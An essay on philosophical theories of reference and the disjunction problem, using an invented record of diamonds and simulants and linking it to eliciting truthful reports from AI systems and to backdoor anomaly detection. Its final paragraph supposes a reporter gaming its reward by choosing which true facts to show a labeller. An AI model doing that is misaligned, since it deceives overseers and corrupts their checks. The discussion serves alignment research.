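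ARC is still pursuing the larger aim. Its executive director writes in *Returning to ARC* that the main task is still to find mechanistic explanations of what networks do and use them to detect and correct misalignment. In a comment on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a critique of the programme, someone who had rejoined ARC claimed to have much clearer answers to most of the critique's questions in 2026 than in 2025. Researchers outside ARC have also adopted the 2022 definition, for example in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026). The most studied application is to backdoors, hidden triggers that an attacker has trained into a network. Experimenters who plant the triggers know exactly which cases are anomalous, so they don't have to decide what counts as a fake.

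## The repairs that count uses

The naive causal standard ignores proportions, whereas ARC's worst-case rule allows a small share of the trusted cases to be bad. Several philosophers base their repair entirely on proportions. If one kind of thing causes most uses of a word, they take that kind to be the referent and treat the other uses as mistakes.

Counting uses explains why an occasional mistake doesn't change what a word means. It doesn't require anyone to list good viewing conditions or decide which possible world is nearest. Someone who knew only which stones people had come across and what they had called them could work out what the word refers to. That would suit a developer who has a file of labels but no access to the labellers' thoughts. Counting also allows a word's referent to change when a mistake spreads, as has happened with some words.

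### Many uses instead of one naming

Early causal theories of names held that someone names a thing, other people pick up the name intending to use it for the same thing, and the chain of borrowing leads back to the first naming. Evans (1973), in *The Causal Theory of Names*, challenged this account with the example of Madagascar. The name once referred to part of the African mainland, and Marco Polo transferred it to the island after misunderstanding a report from Malay or Arab sailors. Michaelson (2022), in *The Vagaries of Reference*, simplifies the history by supposing that Polo always intended to use the name as the sailors did, and that everyone who learned it from him did the same. The chain then leads back to the mainland, even though "Madagascar" now refers to the island.

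Evans proposed that a name refers to the dominant source of the information people associate with it. A piece of information comes from whatever caused people to acquire it, even if they attribute it to something else. Most of what people now believe about Madagascar comes from the island, so the name refers to the island.

Evans was writing about names, but his idea suits "diamond" fairly well because it counts information rather than uses. A shopper who glances at a cubic zirconia learns little except that it glitters. What people know about diamond's hardness, chemistry and mines comes from diamonds, even if they have called many fakes "diamond". It is hard to say, though, how much weight to give each piece of information. A woman who has worn the same cubic zirconia for forty years may have learned more about "her diamond" than about any real one. Yang (2017), in *On Causal Theories of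 Proper Names*, argues that Evans's theory also gives unintuitive results when information comes from the wrong source, and when we ask under what description something is the source. A diamond is a source of information as a diamond, but also as a gem and as a crystal.

Michael Devitt kept the chains of borrowing but tied each word to its referent at many points. *Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms* (Devitt and Porter, 2021) summarises his view that people fix a word's referent in an initial naming and probably also in later "groundings", which are uses that connect the word directly with the thing. A jeweller grounds "diamond" when she says it with a diamond in her tweezers. Someone who reads the word in a novel only borrows its referent from earlier users. With so many groundings, one early mistake has little effect on what the word refers to.

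Michaelson describes how Devitt's 1981 account handles the name "Madagascar". The Portuguese captain Diogo Dias came upon the island around 1500. Suppose he called it "Madagascar" because his maps showed a large island of that name. One thought behind his words used the name and was still about the mainland, its established referent, while another was about the island in front of him. A use that comes from divided thoughts like these counts against the established referent, and the referent changes once such uses become widespread enough.

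Whenever a shopper mistakes cubic zirconia for diamond, she likewise grounds the word "diamond" in cubic zirconia. She is still wrong to call it a diamond, because the word's earlier groundings in diamonds outweigh hers. But if enough people keep making her mistake, at some point the word will correctly apply to cubic zirconia too.

### The most common cause

Hilary Putnam's 1975 account of "water" explicitly relies on the majority of uses. He held that someone who points at a glass and says "this is water" presupposes that the liquid in it is the same as most of what she and other speakers have called "water". If the glass contains gin, she has made a mistake and the word keeps its meaning. Whether the word applies to a new case depends on the same relation. Kuukkanen (2010), in *Kuhn on Essentialism and the Causal Theory of Reference*, defends Thomas Kuhn's objection to this part of the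 theory, that a single essential property may be necessary for belonging to a kind without being sufficient. Being carbon, for example, is necessary for being a diamond, but graphite is carbon too.

The majority clause is easy to try on the stone record. In the table below, a kind's share is the proportion of all uses of "diamond" that it caused. Its efficiency is the proportion of encounters with it in which people said "diamond". (Engineers who test classifiers call these two proportions precision and recall.)

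| Kind of stone | Share of uses at a glance | Efficiency at a glance | Share of uses after the probe | Efficiency after the probe |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Diamond | 27% | 95% | 91% | 100% |
| Cubic zirconia | 57% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Glass | 13% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Moissanite | 3% | 100% | 9% | 100% |

Cubic zirconia causes most uses of "diamond" made at a glance, so by Putnam's clause the word refers to zirconium oxide. The buyer who calls a cubic zirconia a diamond would then be right, and someone who calls a real diamond a diamond would be wrong.

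This result depends on how many fakes people meet. People call 40 percent of cubic zirconias "diamond", so if the record contained fewer than 475 cubic zirconias instead of 1,000, diamonds would be the most common cause of the word's use. With fewer than 200, diamonds would cause more than half of the uses. A manufacturer could therefore change the word's meaning by making and selling more cubic zirconias, without any change in people's eyesight, training or intentions. Those sales would also make earlier lies about the stones true.

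After the probe, diamond has 91 percent of the uses, so the majority clause gives the right answer. The clause also excludes moissanite, which the probe can't detect, but only because moissanite is rare. If there were more than 200 moissanites, the clause would give moissanite as the answer.

The clause also works only if the candidates are single kinds. "Diamond or cubic zirconia" accounts for 84 percent of the uses made at a glance, so if disjunctions could be candidates, Fodor's original argument would apply again.

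### The most efficient cause

Robert Rupert counts in the other direction. Rupert (1999), in *The Best Test Theory of Extension*, starts from the kinds and compares how reliably each one produces a given term in a person's thought. The success rate of a kind K for a term *t* is

(times that Ks have caused *t*) ÷ (times that Ks have caused any term at all).

The term refers to the natural kind with the highest rate. Rupert's example is "horse". Perhaps only 5 percent of his thoughts of horses come from meeting a horse, since conversation and chains of reasoning cause most of the others. But when a horse causes him to think of anything, he almost always thinks "horse". A cow on a dark night may occasionally cause the same thought, but cows usually cause other thoughts.

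The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an invented log in which one kind has triggered a term in four of six encounters and another kind has triggered it in three of three. The first kind is the more common cause, but on Rupert's theory the term refers to the second.

Efficiency solves two problems that the majority clause can't. It doesn't depend directly on sales, since cubic zirconia would still score 40 percent if ten times as many were sold. A disjunction also never scores higher than its best member, because its rate is the average of its members' rates, weighted by how often people meet each kind. "Diamond or cubic zirconia" scores 590 out of 1,200, or 49 percent, while diamond alone scores 95 percent.

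However, in the record at a glance, people called all 20 moissanites "diamond" but only 190 of the 200 diamonds, so a simple comparison of rates implies that "diamond" refers to moissanite. A rare and perfect lookalike can have a higher rate than the real thing because it looks slightly more like what people expect.

Rupert's requirement that the winning rate be higher by a statistically significant margin gives him a partial defence. If the two stones were equally likely to prompt the word, all ten misses would still fall among the diamonds about 38 percent of the time, so 20 out of 20 is not significantly better than 190 out of 200. Moissanite therefore doesn't become the referent, but neither does diamond. The referent also depends on sales again. With about 70 moissanites, all called "diamond", the chance of such a result would fall below 5 percent, the usual threshold for significance,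 and moissanite would become the referent. After the probe, the two stones tie at 100 percent, and no number of further encounters will separate them while people rely on the probe alone.

Rupert discusses a case much like this one in his reply to Peter Godfrey-Smith, who had argued that different creatures need different kinds of reliability. An animal that loses nothing by attacking the wrong prey should miss as little real prey as possible, and can tolerate false alarms. A female for whom mating with the wrong species is very harmful should avoid false alarms, even if she overlooks nine suitable males in ten. Rupert answers that her own species could still have the highest success rate, since 10 percent may be more than any other kind achieves. He then imagines males of another species that are harmless to mate with and trigger her term for suitable males more reliably than suitable males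 do. His theory implies that the term refers to the other species, and he is not sure that this is wrong, because she still produces offspring. A similar result is harder to accept for moissanite when a buyer has paid for a diamond.

The theory relies heavily on its restriction to natural kinds. Rupert counts as natural any kind that the successful non-psychological sciences find interesting and useful. That excludes "diamond or moissanite" and "fox on a dark night", but it may not exclude enough. Suppose all ten diamonds people missed were yellow because they contained nitrogen. Diamonds without that nitrogen would then score 190 out of 190, higher than diamond as a whole, and gemmologists do classify diamonds by their nitrogen. Rupert considers letting the overlap of two natural kinds count as a natural kind, but worries that this would admit far too many kinds.

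Questions can also compete with pigs as the referent of a child's term for pigs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a child who often fails to recognise pigs but always thinks of one when somebody asks which animal goes "oink, oink". The question causes the thought more efficiently than pigs do, so on this account the child's term would refer to the question, if questions are a natural kind.

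Rupert offered this principle for simple terms in one person's thought whose reference does not depend on any of that person's intentions, not as a theory of public words. His best candidate is an infant's term for objects. He expects terms such as "tiger" and "gold" to need a further principle that builds on the basic ones, so "diamond" probably needs one too.

### Whose uses count

The obvious response to all these results is that the record gives every encounter the same weight. A shopper's glance into a window counts as much as a gemmologist's examination with instruments. Each of the several ways to change the weights needs its own justification.

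One repair is to give experts more votes. Suppose the tested uses stand for expert opinion and are counted together with the uses at a glance. Cubic zirconia then leads diamond by 400 to 390. Diamond takes the lead if each tested use counts slightly over 5 percent more than a use at a glance, and gets a majority if it counts about 1.8 times as much. These weights are modest because people in the record test every stone. If they had tested only one in a hundred, each tested use would have to count more than 105 times as much as a use at a glance just to put diamond ahead. No weight seems right for every word, and choosing experts for their skill with diamonds is circular, as it was with the gem laboratories. Choosing them because they can detect more differences avoids the circularity, but someone who can detect every difference between two stones still has to decide which differences matter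 to the word.

Experts could help Rupert's account more directly. If only uses by gemmologists with magnifiers as well as probes count, moissanite's success rate falls to zero and "diamond" refers to diamond, at least until someone makes a simulant that passes both tests.

Counting only groundings excludes uses in novels, conversations and questions about pigs. It excludes nothing from the stone record, because every use there came from a person looking at a stone. Devitt could add that a use reinforces the established referent only when the thoughts behind it agree, and that a shopper's thoughts about a cubic zirconia do not. But those thoughts disagree only because "diamond" already refers to diamond, so this reply requires an earlier period in which uses determined what the word refers to.

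Counting only groundings also means assuming that the descriptions people attach to a word play no part in fixing its referent. Devitt and Porter tested this assumption by telling participants about medieval biologists who observed wildebeests, misjudged what they saw, and described the "catoblepas", a bull-like animal with a very heavy head, scales and poisonous breath. Catoblepas are wildebeests if groundings fix the referent, but have never existed if the description does. Devitt and Porter had participants write their own statements using the word, and hoped that the answers would favour groundings. They found evidence for both, and participants contradicted one another and themselves. They concluded that no single theory of reference fits every natural kind term, although they also thought that a word the participants had only just learned made a poor test.

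Another option is to give each speaker one vote, so that one person's many uses can't decide what everyone means. Suppose the record contains 190 uses prompted by diamonds and 400 mistaken uses prompted by cubic zirconia. If 19 jewellers made the 190 uses, ten each, and 400 shoppers made one mistake each, cubic zirconia wins by 400 votes to 19. With the same totals, diamond wins by 190 to 1 if 190 people each saw one diamond and a single salesman made all 400 mistakes. Voting by speaker also assumes that each person's uses settle what she means before the votes are added up, and for some people those uses give the wrong meaning. On Rupert's theory, which already works person by person, an apprentice who has handled only cubic zirconia has a term that refers to cubic zirconia, because Rupert sets the success rate at zero for any kind she has never met, including diamond.

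Counting only uses before 1975 looks more promising, because cubic zirconia did not reach the market until the late 1970s and moissanite came later. Without those two, diamond accounts for 68 percent of the uses at a glance and is also the most efficient cause. But ending the count in 1975 because the fakes arrived afterwards assumes that they are fakes. A neutral rule would include later uses, perhaps giving older ones less weight.

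The rate at which old uses lose weight makes a great difference. Suppose that people make 190 correct uses a year for a century, and that cubic zirconia then appears and causes another 400 a year. If all uses count equally, cubic zirconia overtakes diamond after about 90 years. If a use loses a tenth of its weight every year, it overtakes diamond in the seventh year. Michaelson objects that Devitt's account needs a voting scheme of this sort, with a discount for old uses and presumably a bonus for uses based on perception. A heavy discount makes reference unstable, while a light one means that Dias and his crew go on saying false things about the mainland long after they have landed on the island. Michaelson thinks Evans's theory needs such a scheme too. He finds this an odd position for causal theorists, since their theory appealed to many people partly because it avoided the voting schemes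 that earlier philosophers had needed to weigh one description against another.

He looks instead at what happened next. Whether Dias made a mistake or unintentionally gave the island its name depends on whether his use turned out to be the first significant step towards a new practice, just as a recording is the first example of a musical style only if others take the style up. This avoids choosing a discount, but it still involves some counting, because Michaelson says a practice exists when people routinely use a name to coordinate their thoughts and actions on something, and he leaves open when the old practice ends. The buyers and sellers in the stone record, for example, routinely coordinate on cubic zirconias by calling them diamonds.

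### Eight theories and 240 combinations

Adjusting the weights one example at a time could go on indefinitely. In *Disjunction and Distality*, Roche and Sober ask more generally whether any theory that determines what a belief is about using only the probabilities connecting it with its possible causes could solve both the disjunction problem and the distality problem. The distality problem is to explain why a word refers to the object rather than, say, an image of it.

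Roche and Sober set a deliberately low standard. A theory passes each test if it gives the right answer for even one set of probabilities that meets the test's conditions, so they regard a pass as only a minor victory but a failure as fatal. Let B be the event that someone has the belief, or in this case says "diamond". To pass the disjunction test, a theory must select X over both Y and "X or Y", where X and Y never occur together and each sometimes accompanies B. To pass the distality test, it must select the right link in a causal chain that runs from an earlier cause to X, then to a later cause such as an image, and finally to B. Each link makes the later ones more likely and "screens off" what came before it. For example, once we know whether the image occurred, learning whether there was a diamond doesn't change the probability of B.

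The table gives their eight basic theories in words, with their verdicts. The last column is a quick application of each theory to the stone record. It treats the proportions as probabilities and allows any combination of the four kinds as a candidate.

| "Diamond" means X if and only if ... | Passes on disjunction | Passes on distality | Result on the stone record |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1: X is certain, given B | No | No | Any of the four kinds |
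| T2: B is certain, given X | Yes | No | Moissanite |
| T3: B makes X more likely | Yes | No | Several answers at once |
| T4: X makes B more likely | Yes | No | Several answers at once |
| T5: X is more probable, given B, than any rival | No | Yes | Any of the four kinds |
| T6: B is more probable, given X, than given any rival | Yes | No | Moissanite |
| T7: B raises the probability of X more than that of any rival | Yes | No | Diamond, cubic zirconia or moissanite |
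| T8: X raises the probability of B more than any rival does | Yes | No | Moissanite |

No theory passes both tests, and none selects diamond on the record. T5, the rule of the most common cause, fails the disjunction test because "X or Y" is always more probable than X when each sometimes accompanies B. T6 is modelled on Rupert's theory, without the restriction to natural kinds. It passes the disjunction test, but passing guarantees only that it gets some case right.

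A repair can pass a test with glass and still fail with cubic zirconia. People say "diamond" in 17 percent of all encounters in the record, but in only 3 percent of those with glass. Although glass causes some uses of the word, it makes the word less likely, so T3, T4 and T7 can exclude a rival of this sort. They can't exclude cubic zirconia, which makes the word more likely. T7 measures how far B raises the probability of each candidate, and these amounts add up for kinds that never overlap. If B raises the probability of both diamond and cubic zirconia, it raises the probability of "diamond or cubic zirconia" by more than it raises either one alone.

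T6 fails on distality for a reason that applies to any theory based on efficiency. Because the image screens off the diamond,

Pr(B | diamond) = Pr(B | image) × Pr(image | diamond) + Pr(B | no image) × Pr(no image | diamond).

The efficiency of diamond is thus an average of the efficiency of the image and the lower efficiency of its absence, so the image is the more efficient cause unless every diamond produces it. Suppose that 95 percent of diamonds produce a certain glitter, and that people say "diamond" whenever they see it and at no other time. The efficiency of diamond is then 95 percent, and that of the glitter is 100 percent.

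T5 can avoid this result. If diamonds produce many different images, and each leads to the word, a diamond may be more probable, given the word, than any one image. Roche and Sober point out that a diamond may still be no more probable than the disjunction of all those images. The same difficulty arises for Fodor's reply about intermediaries.

Roche and Sober prove that combining the theories, such as T5 with T6, does not solve the problem. T3 and T4 are equivalent, because whenever B makes X more likely, X makes B more likely. That leaves seven distinct theories, which give 120 combinations of two or more. Joining the conditions in each combination by "and" or by "or" gives 240 hybrids, and all of them fail. A hybrid that requires both conditions rules out whatever either one rules out, so including T5 makes it rule out X in favour of "X or Y", and including T6 makes it rule out X in favour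 of the image. A hybrid that requires only one of the conditions allows whatever either one allows, so it allows the disjunction if it includes T5 and the image if it includes T6. Similar arguments apply to the remaining hybrids. Replacing these measures with the correlation coefficient, or with a standard measure of shared information, does not help with distality either.

Roche and Sober found one rule that passes both tests. It selects the X with the largest value of Pr(X | B)² − Pr(X)². They don't recommend it, since nothing explains why one should square the probabilities rather than cube them, and it fails on disjunction when X and Y both make B more likely. On the stone record, it selects "diamond, cubic zirconia or moissanite". They still think the approach deserves more work, and compare giving it up now to abandoning explanations by natural selection because some have failed.

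Their proof doesn't apply to Rupert's own theory, because he restricts the candidates to natural kinds, and that restriction doesn't depend on probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the restriction may be his only way to exclude images, which would otherwise rank highest on efficiency. An image of a diamond is presumably not a natural kind, but moissanite is one by any chemist's standard, so the restriction doesn't exclude it.

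## What speakers take back once the kinds are told apart

A theory that counts uses of a word still counts those that speakers later take back. When a shopper calls a cubic zirconia a diamond, her remark counts as a use prompted by cubic zirconia. If a jeweller then tests the stone and tells her what it is, she will say that she thought it was a diamond. She is unlikely to say that cubic zirconia must be one sort of diamond.

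Her reaction suggests another repair, the withdrawal test. A use was a mistake if the speaker would take it back once she knew what had prompted it. If everyone in the stone record reacted as she does, they would take back 510 of the 700 uses made at a glance, and the 190 they kept would all be about diamonds. The test doesn't depend on how many moissanites are sold. Two thousand of them would have defeated a majority rule, but here they would only lead more people to take the word back.

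### Why the buyer accepts correction

It isn't obvious why the buyer should take back her claim that the stone is a diamond. Her idea of a diamond may be only a clear, glittering, expensive stone, and cubic zirconia fits that well enough except for the price. Putnam describes being in the same position with trees in *The Meaning of "Meaning"*. He can't tell an elm from a beech and has exactly the same idea of both, yet when he says "elm" he is talking about elms.

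Putnam explains this by what he calls the division of linguistic labour. Some people wear gold rings, some sell them, and others have the job of telling whether a ring is really gold. Anyone who cares about gold has to learn the word, but not the tests, because she can rely on the people who know them. He compares such a word to a steamship, which takes a crew to run, rather than a hammer, which one person can use. Some words, such as "chair", don't work like this, but he conjectures that every linguistic community has at least some that do.

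On this account, the buyer defers to the jeweller because the buyer never claimed to be the judge of what a diamond is. This also removes a difficulty for theories that count uses, which had to decide how many votes to give each expert. One gemmologist is enough, since any number of shoppers would take back what they had said once they learned what she had found.

But a gemmologist has nobody to defer to, and experts make mistakes too. Putnam imagines a piece of metal, X, that nobody in Archimedes' time could have told from gold. Archimedes calls it gold. If he watched us melt X and it separated into two metals, he wouldn't need our theory to see that it was behaving unlike everything else he called gold, and he would conclude that it might not be gold. Putnam has no doubt that Archimedes would agree X wasn't gold once somebody explained the difference in structure. Archimedes was therefore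 already wrong when he first called X gold.

Putnam recognizes that someone might object that Archimedes would have insisted X had all the properties it takes to be gold, however it melted. He grants that we can't be certain how ancient Greek words worked, though he thinks there is no serious doubt about English ones. The withdrawal test therefore assumes that speakers use the word for whatever is the same stuff as the usual samples and shares what Putnam calls their "important" physical properties, an assumption that could turn out to be false. Speakers who have never considered which properties are important may have no settled disposition for the test to detect.

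### When past use did not select one kind

In *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973), Hartry Field examined a word of this sort, "mass" as physicists used it before relativity. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that the word partially referred to both proper mass and relativistic mass, but did not determinately refer to either.

In Newton's physics, a body's momentum is its mass times its velocity, and its mass is the same for every observer. According to relativity, no single quantity has both properties. Relativistic mass gives the right momentum, but it grows with speed. Proper mass is the same for every observer, but multiplying it by the velocity gives too small a momentum. For a body moving at 60 percent of the speed of light, the relativistic mass is 1.25 times the proper mass. At the speeds Newton could measure, the difference is far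 too small to notice, so his use of the word "mass" did not select one quantity over the other.

A sentence that contains such a word is true if it comes out true for every candidate, false if it comes out false for every candidate, and otherwise neither. "The Sun has more mass than the Moon" is true for both relativistic mass and proper mass, so Newton spoke the truth when he said such things. "Momentum is mass times velocity" is true only for relativistic mass, and "mass is the same for every observer" is true only for proper mass, so neither sentence has a truth value. But the conjunction of the two is false for both quantities, and therefore false. This is odd, since neither half is false, but it fits Newton's error quite well, because he went wrong in believing the two things together.

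Partial reference differs from a disjunctive meaning. If "diamond" meant "diamond or moissanite", a jeweller who called a moissanite a diamond would be right. If the word partially referred to diamond and partially to the wider category that includes both stones, he would be neither right nor wrong. The table applies Field's rule to the stone record with different pairs of candidates.

| Candidates for "diamond" | Uses | True | False | Neither |
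|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Diamond; moissanite | 220 after the probe | 0 | 0 | 220 |
| Diamond; "diamond or moissanite" | 220 after the probe | 200 | 0 | 20 |
| Diamond; "diamond or moissanite" | 700 at a glance | 190 | 490 | 20 |
| Diamond; "any of the four kinds" | 700 at a glance | 190 | 0 | 510 |

The result depends heavily on the candidates. In the first row, even a jeweller who calls a diamond a diamond fails to say anything true, because his sentence would be false if the word referred to moissanite. In the last row, nobody ever makes a mistake, which is the original disjunction problem. Field's rule therefore can't solve the problem by itself. Something else has to produce the list of candidates, and the rule applies if nothing narrows that list to one. For Newton's "mass", physics supplied a short list. "Miasma" might be another such word, if people had blamed it for both infections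 and food poisoning.

### Why jadeite kept the name "jade"

Jade is the standard example of one name for two minerals, and the example for which Fodor's symmetric links seemed to give no meaning. The minerals are nephrite, a silicate of calcium and magnesium that usually contains some iron, and jadeite, a silicate of sodium and aluminium. Putnam used the example in 1975 and said that the Chinese did not recognise a difference between them.

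Joseph LaPorte corrected this history in *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change* (2004). Chinese carvers had worked nephrite for thousands of years before jadeite began to arrive from Burma in large quantities in the late eighteenth century. They could see that the new stone was different and had a separate name for it, *feicui*, but they also came to call it *yu*, their word for jade. Near the end of that century, the scholar Ji Yun recalled that people in his youth had hardly regarded *feicui* as jade, and remarked that it now cost far more than real jade.

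Europeans confused the two minerals without noticing. Spaniards in the Americas learned of green stones that were supposed to cure pains in the side, and called them *piedra de ijada*, "stone of the flank", from which we get "jade". Many of the green stones prized in Central America were jadeite. Europeans later used the same name for carvings from China, which were mostly nephrite. In 1863, the French mineralogist Alexis Damour finally showed by chemical analysis that the Burmese stone was a separate mineral, which he named jadeite.

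Suppose a European collector in 1860 owned a nephrite bowl and a jadeite pendant and called them both jade. If she had later read Damour's analysis, she would probably have kept calling them that, since that is what people did. By the withdrawal test, then, she had made no mistake about either, and her word already covered both minerals.

The Chinese case is harder to describe as a discovery, because the people who extended *yu* to jadeite knew that it was a different stone. LaPorte holds that earlier use had left open whether the word covered jadeite, and that speakers settled the question when it came up. They could have kept the word for nephrite without getting anything wrong. If he is right, asking what speakers would take back only shows which choice they made, and the same test would have classed jadeite as fake *yu* if the carvers had disliked it.

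Partial reference fits this history better. Before jadeite arrived, *yu* partially referred to nephrite alone and partially to a wider category that also included jadeite. A carver who called a piece of nephrite *yu* spoke the truth on either reading. If he had called a jadeite boulder from Burma *yu*, his remark would have been neither true nor false. When speakers settled on the wider category, the word lost one of its candidate referents, but their ancestors had not been wrong to use it as they did. Field called this kind of change denotational refinement.

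Nephrite and jadeite are different minerals, just as diamond and moissanite are, so chemistry doesn't explain why jadeite kept the name "jade" while cubic zirconia lost the name "diamond". People wanted jade to be tough enough to carve finely, with a good polish and the right colours, and both minerals are. Someone who learned that her bangle was jadeite had lost nothing, and might find that it was worth more than she had thought, whereas someone who learns that her diamond is cubic zirconia has lost most of what she paid.

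The order of events also mattered. Chemists had known since the 1790s that diamond is carbon, so when cubic zirconia reached the shops in the 1970s the trade already had a standard to reject it by, and a separate name to sell it under. By the time anyone analysed jade, both minerals were already called jade. (The word doesn't cover every stone with the right look, though. Dealers sometimes sell serpentine, a softer green stone, as "new jade", and gemmologists treat it as an imitation.)

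This explanation relies on what buyers wanted, as a function theory would. It accounts for the decision speakers made about jadeite, but it doesn't show that their earlier use of "jade" had already determined that decision.

### Diamonds from a factory

A laboratory-grown diamond has the same composition and crystal structure as a mined one. General Electric announced in 1955 that it had made diamonds in a press, and people usually called such stones "synthetic diamonds". The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) publishes guides for jewellers on which descriptions it considers deceptive. For decades these defined a diamond as a *natural* mineral, but the FTC removed the word "natural" in 2018. It explained that mined stones had been the only diamonds on the market when it adopted the definition in 1956, and that laboratory-grown stones have essentially the same optical, physical and chemical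 properties.

The FTC still expects sellers to disclose that a stone is laboratory-grown, and its guides treat calling one "real", "genuine" or "natural" as deceptive. GIA has continued to call these stones diamonds while changing how it reports on them. It dropped the word "synthetic" from its reports in 2019, and in 2020 it announced that it would give them the same detailed colour and clarity grades as mined diamonds. In 2025 it replaced those grades with two broad classes, "premium" and "standard", because nearly all the laboratory-grown stones it saw fell within a narrow range of quality.

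The FTC's ruling that these stones are diamonds was part discovery and part decision. People discovered by measurement that the stones have diamond's structure, and the FTC gave that as its reason. But the FTC had to decide that the word "diamond" depends on structure and not origin, because no measurement shows this. A factory-made rock that matched a meteorite atom for atom would still not be a meteorite. Someone who likewise counted only stones from the earth as diamonds would not have contradicted any laboratory result.

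The history of the word suggests that most speakers did not think a diamond had to be natural. They spoke of "synthetic diamonds" for sixty years before the FTC changed its definition, and the phrase never sounded like a contradiction, as "synthetic meteorite" does. To that extent, the FTC brought its definition into line with a meaning the word already had. It did decide how much sellers must disclose. Customers who see "diamond" alone in an advertisement are likely to expect a mined stone, and the disclosure rule protects them whatever the word refers to.

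A buyer who pays for a mined diamond and receives a laboratory-grown one has a serious complaint, just as the buyer of the cubic zirconia did. But if all she said was "this is a diamond", she may have nothing to take back. If someone asks her whether it is a *real* diamond, she may well say no. A complaint is therefore weak evidence that the word did not apply to the stone, and what a speaker withdraws can depend on how the question is worded.

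Experiments have found the same sensitivity with other words. Tobia (2017), working with George Newman and Joshua Knobe, argues that people apply two sets of criteria to natural kinds, one based on superficial features and the other on deeper causal properties. In one of the group's later experiments, which Devitt and Porter describe, participants read about a fish created by genetically altering salmon. They were more inclined to count it as a salmon in a legal context than in a scientific one.

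### What people do when researchers tell them

Putnam was confident about what English speakers would say, but he did not ask any. Devitt and Porter asked speakers about a similar case, the catoblepas, a medieval beast that turns out to have been a misdescribed wildebeest. They told participants what had prompted the word, then asked whether there had ever been any catoblepas.

Devitt and Porter first asked 80 people, recruited online, what textbooks on the history of science should say about catoblepas. They chose an open question because a ready-made statement can suggest an answer to participants. Of the 53 answers they could classify, 30 treated catoblepas as real animals and 23 denied that they had existed, a split that chance could produce. They discarded the other 27 answers, including one that said the animals were wildebeests, "so there is no such thing as Catoblepas".

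New participants then each judged one statement. Of 38 people who read that catoblepas were real animals that had been falsely described, 34 said this was true. Of 40 others who read that catoblepas did not really exist, 33 said that was true. Average confidence in both groups was more than 8 out of 10. In a further test, 62 people judged both statements, one after the other, and half of them contradicted themselves, nearly always by accepting both. When "did not really exist" came first, 24 out of 31 accepted it, but only 15 out of 31 did when it came second. Another 40 people saw the two statements side by side, and 22 chose only the statement that the animals were real, 16 chose only the other, and two chose both.

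These answers are weak evidence of how speakers treat words like "diamond". The participants had only just met the word, so they had to guess at its meaning, as Devitt and Porter point out. They were also judging someone else's use of it and had said nothing themselves that they could take back. If speakers did treat words like "diamond" this way, that would seriously threaten the withdrawal test, because half would keep the word, half would drop it, and many would do both within a minute.

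Experiments with familiar words are more encouraging for Putnam, but their results differ. Devitt and Porter report that Braisby, Franks and Hampton (1996) asked about cats that turned out to be robots controlled from Mars, and about other surprising discoveries concerning common kinds. Only 58 percent of the responses in one experiment and 76 percent in another fit Putnam's account. Haukioja, Nyquist and Jylkkä (2020) tested five familiar terms and found clear support for the prediction that something with the wrong deep structure doesn't belong to the kind, however it looks. None of their participants contradicted themselves. But they also asked about a planet where H₂O is a greenish solid up to about 800°C, and concluded from the answers that appearance matters too, at least to some extent. Devitt and Porter dispute that conclusion, arguing that anything that behaved so differently would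 probably have a different underlying nature.

Devitt and Porter suspect that what fixes a word's reference varies with what people need the word for. Biologists introduced "echidna" to explain things, so it refers to whatever has the right underlying nature. Ordinary people use "water" mostly for practical purposes, so its familiar properties probably help to fix what it refers to, alongside its hidden structure. When the two conflict, there may be no fact about whether the word applies. This view is close to partial reference, although Devitt and Porter reach it by different reasoning.

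"Diamond" is an everyday word too, but Putnam's example of the gold ring suggests that there is still an answer to whether it applies to moissanite, which looks like diamond but lacks its structure. Most people care that a gold ring is made of gold and doesn't just look like it. Likewise, people who buy diamonds have a practical interest in what the stones are made of, even if they couldn't describe the material, which is why they pay for a laboratory report.

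### What a translator's builders may assume

Fodor could not have used the withdrawal test, because he wanted to explain meaning without presupposing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts causal theories like his with Paul Grice's 1948 account, which explains what a speaker means by an utterance in terms of the effect she intends it to have on people who recognise that intention. Grice assumes that speakers and hearers already have thoughts about things, and the withdrawal test relies on the same assumption. The buyer has to understand what the jeweller tells her and see that it conflicts with what she said. If her withdrawal is described only as one noise following another, it can't be distinguished from the same noise produced by a lie or a threat. Counting only withdrawals that come from learning the truth about the stone would exclude those cases, but it presupposes meaning.

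Someone building a translator for an AI system has a different task. The encyclopedia distinguishes thoughts from signs such as "%", which get their meaning from agreement among people, and leaves the words of English and other languages for a separate explanation. The translator has to get English words right, and the people who use those words already have thoughts. A lexicographer can ask people how they use a word without first having a theory of thought. Developers can do the same, and may rely on what speakers intend, whom they defer to and what they would take back.

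That answers several objections to the other repairs. Fodor complained that one has to know a word's meaning before one can say which conditions are good for applying it. Developers do know what "diamond" means, so they can provide good conditions, such as a magnifier on the bench. Boghossian objected that a physical measure of which altered world is nearest gives no special weight to speakers' intentions. Developers can hold those intentions fixed and vary only the instruments. Dretske's teacher can tell them which property of the stones she was teaching. They can choose experts for their skill with diamonds, which was circular when the aim was to explain what "diamond" means. They can also say that a detector fails when it accepts moissanite, because they can use the fact that its owner wanted a diamond.

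Appealing to intentions alone didn't seem to help, since the same four kinds of stone have been causing people's thoughts about diamonds. The philosophical puzzle remains, but in practice developers don't have to work out what a labeller's thought is about. They can hand her the stone and a magnifier, tell her what the doubled edges indicate, and see whether she changes the label.

### Depending on what people are shown

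The labeller's withdrawal is informative only if what she has been told about the stone is true. If someone tells her falsely that a diamond is cubic zirconia, she will take back a label that was right. In training, developers can send the stones to a laboratory. In a vault that nobody can enter, the information would have to come from the AI system's world model through the reporter, and getting a truthful report out of the model was the original problem. The withdrawal test can help determine what "diamond" should mean in a report, but it can't ensure that the reporter answers truthfully.

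True information can also mislead. A jeweller in 1997 who was shown only a thermal probe's reading would still have called a moissanite a diamond, though nothing he was told was false. The moissanite with the forged GIA inscription carried the number of a real diamond of the same weight, so anyone who checked only the number and the weight would have become more confident that it was a diamond. A reporter rewarded whenever a labeller kept her label could earn more reward by choosing which true facts to show her.

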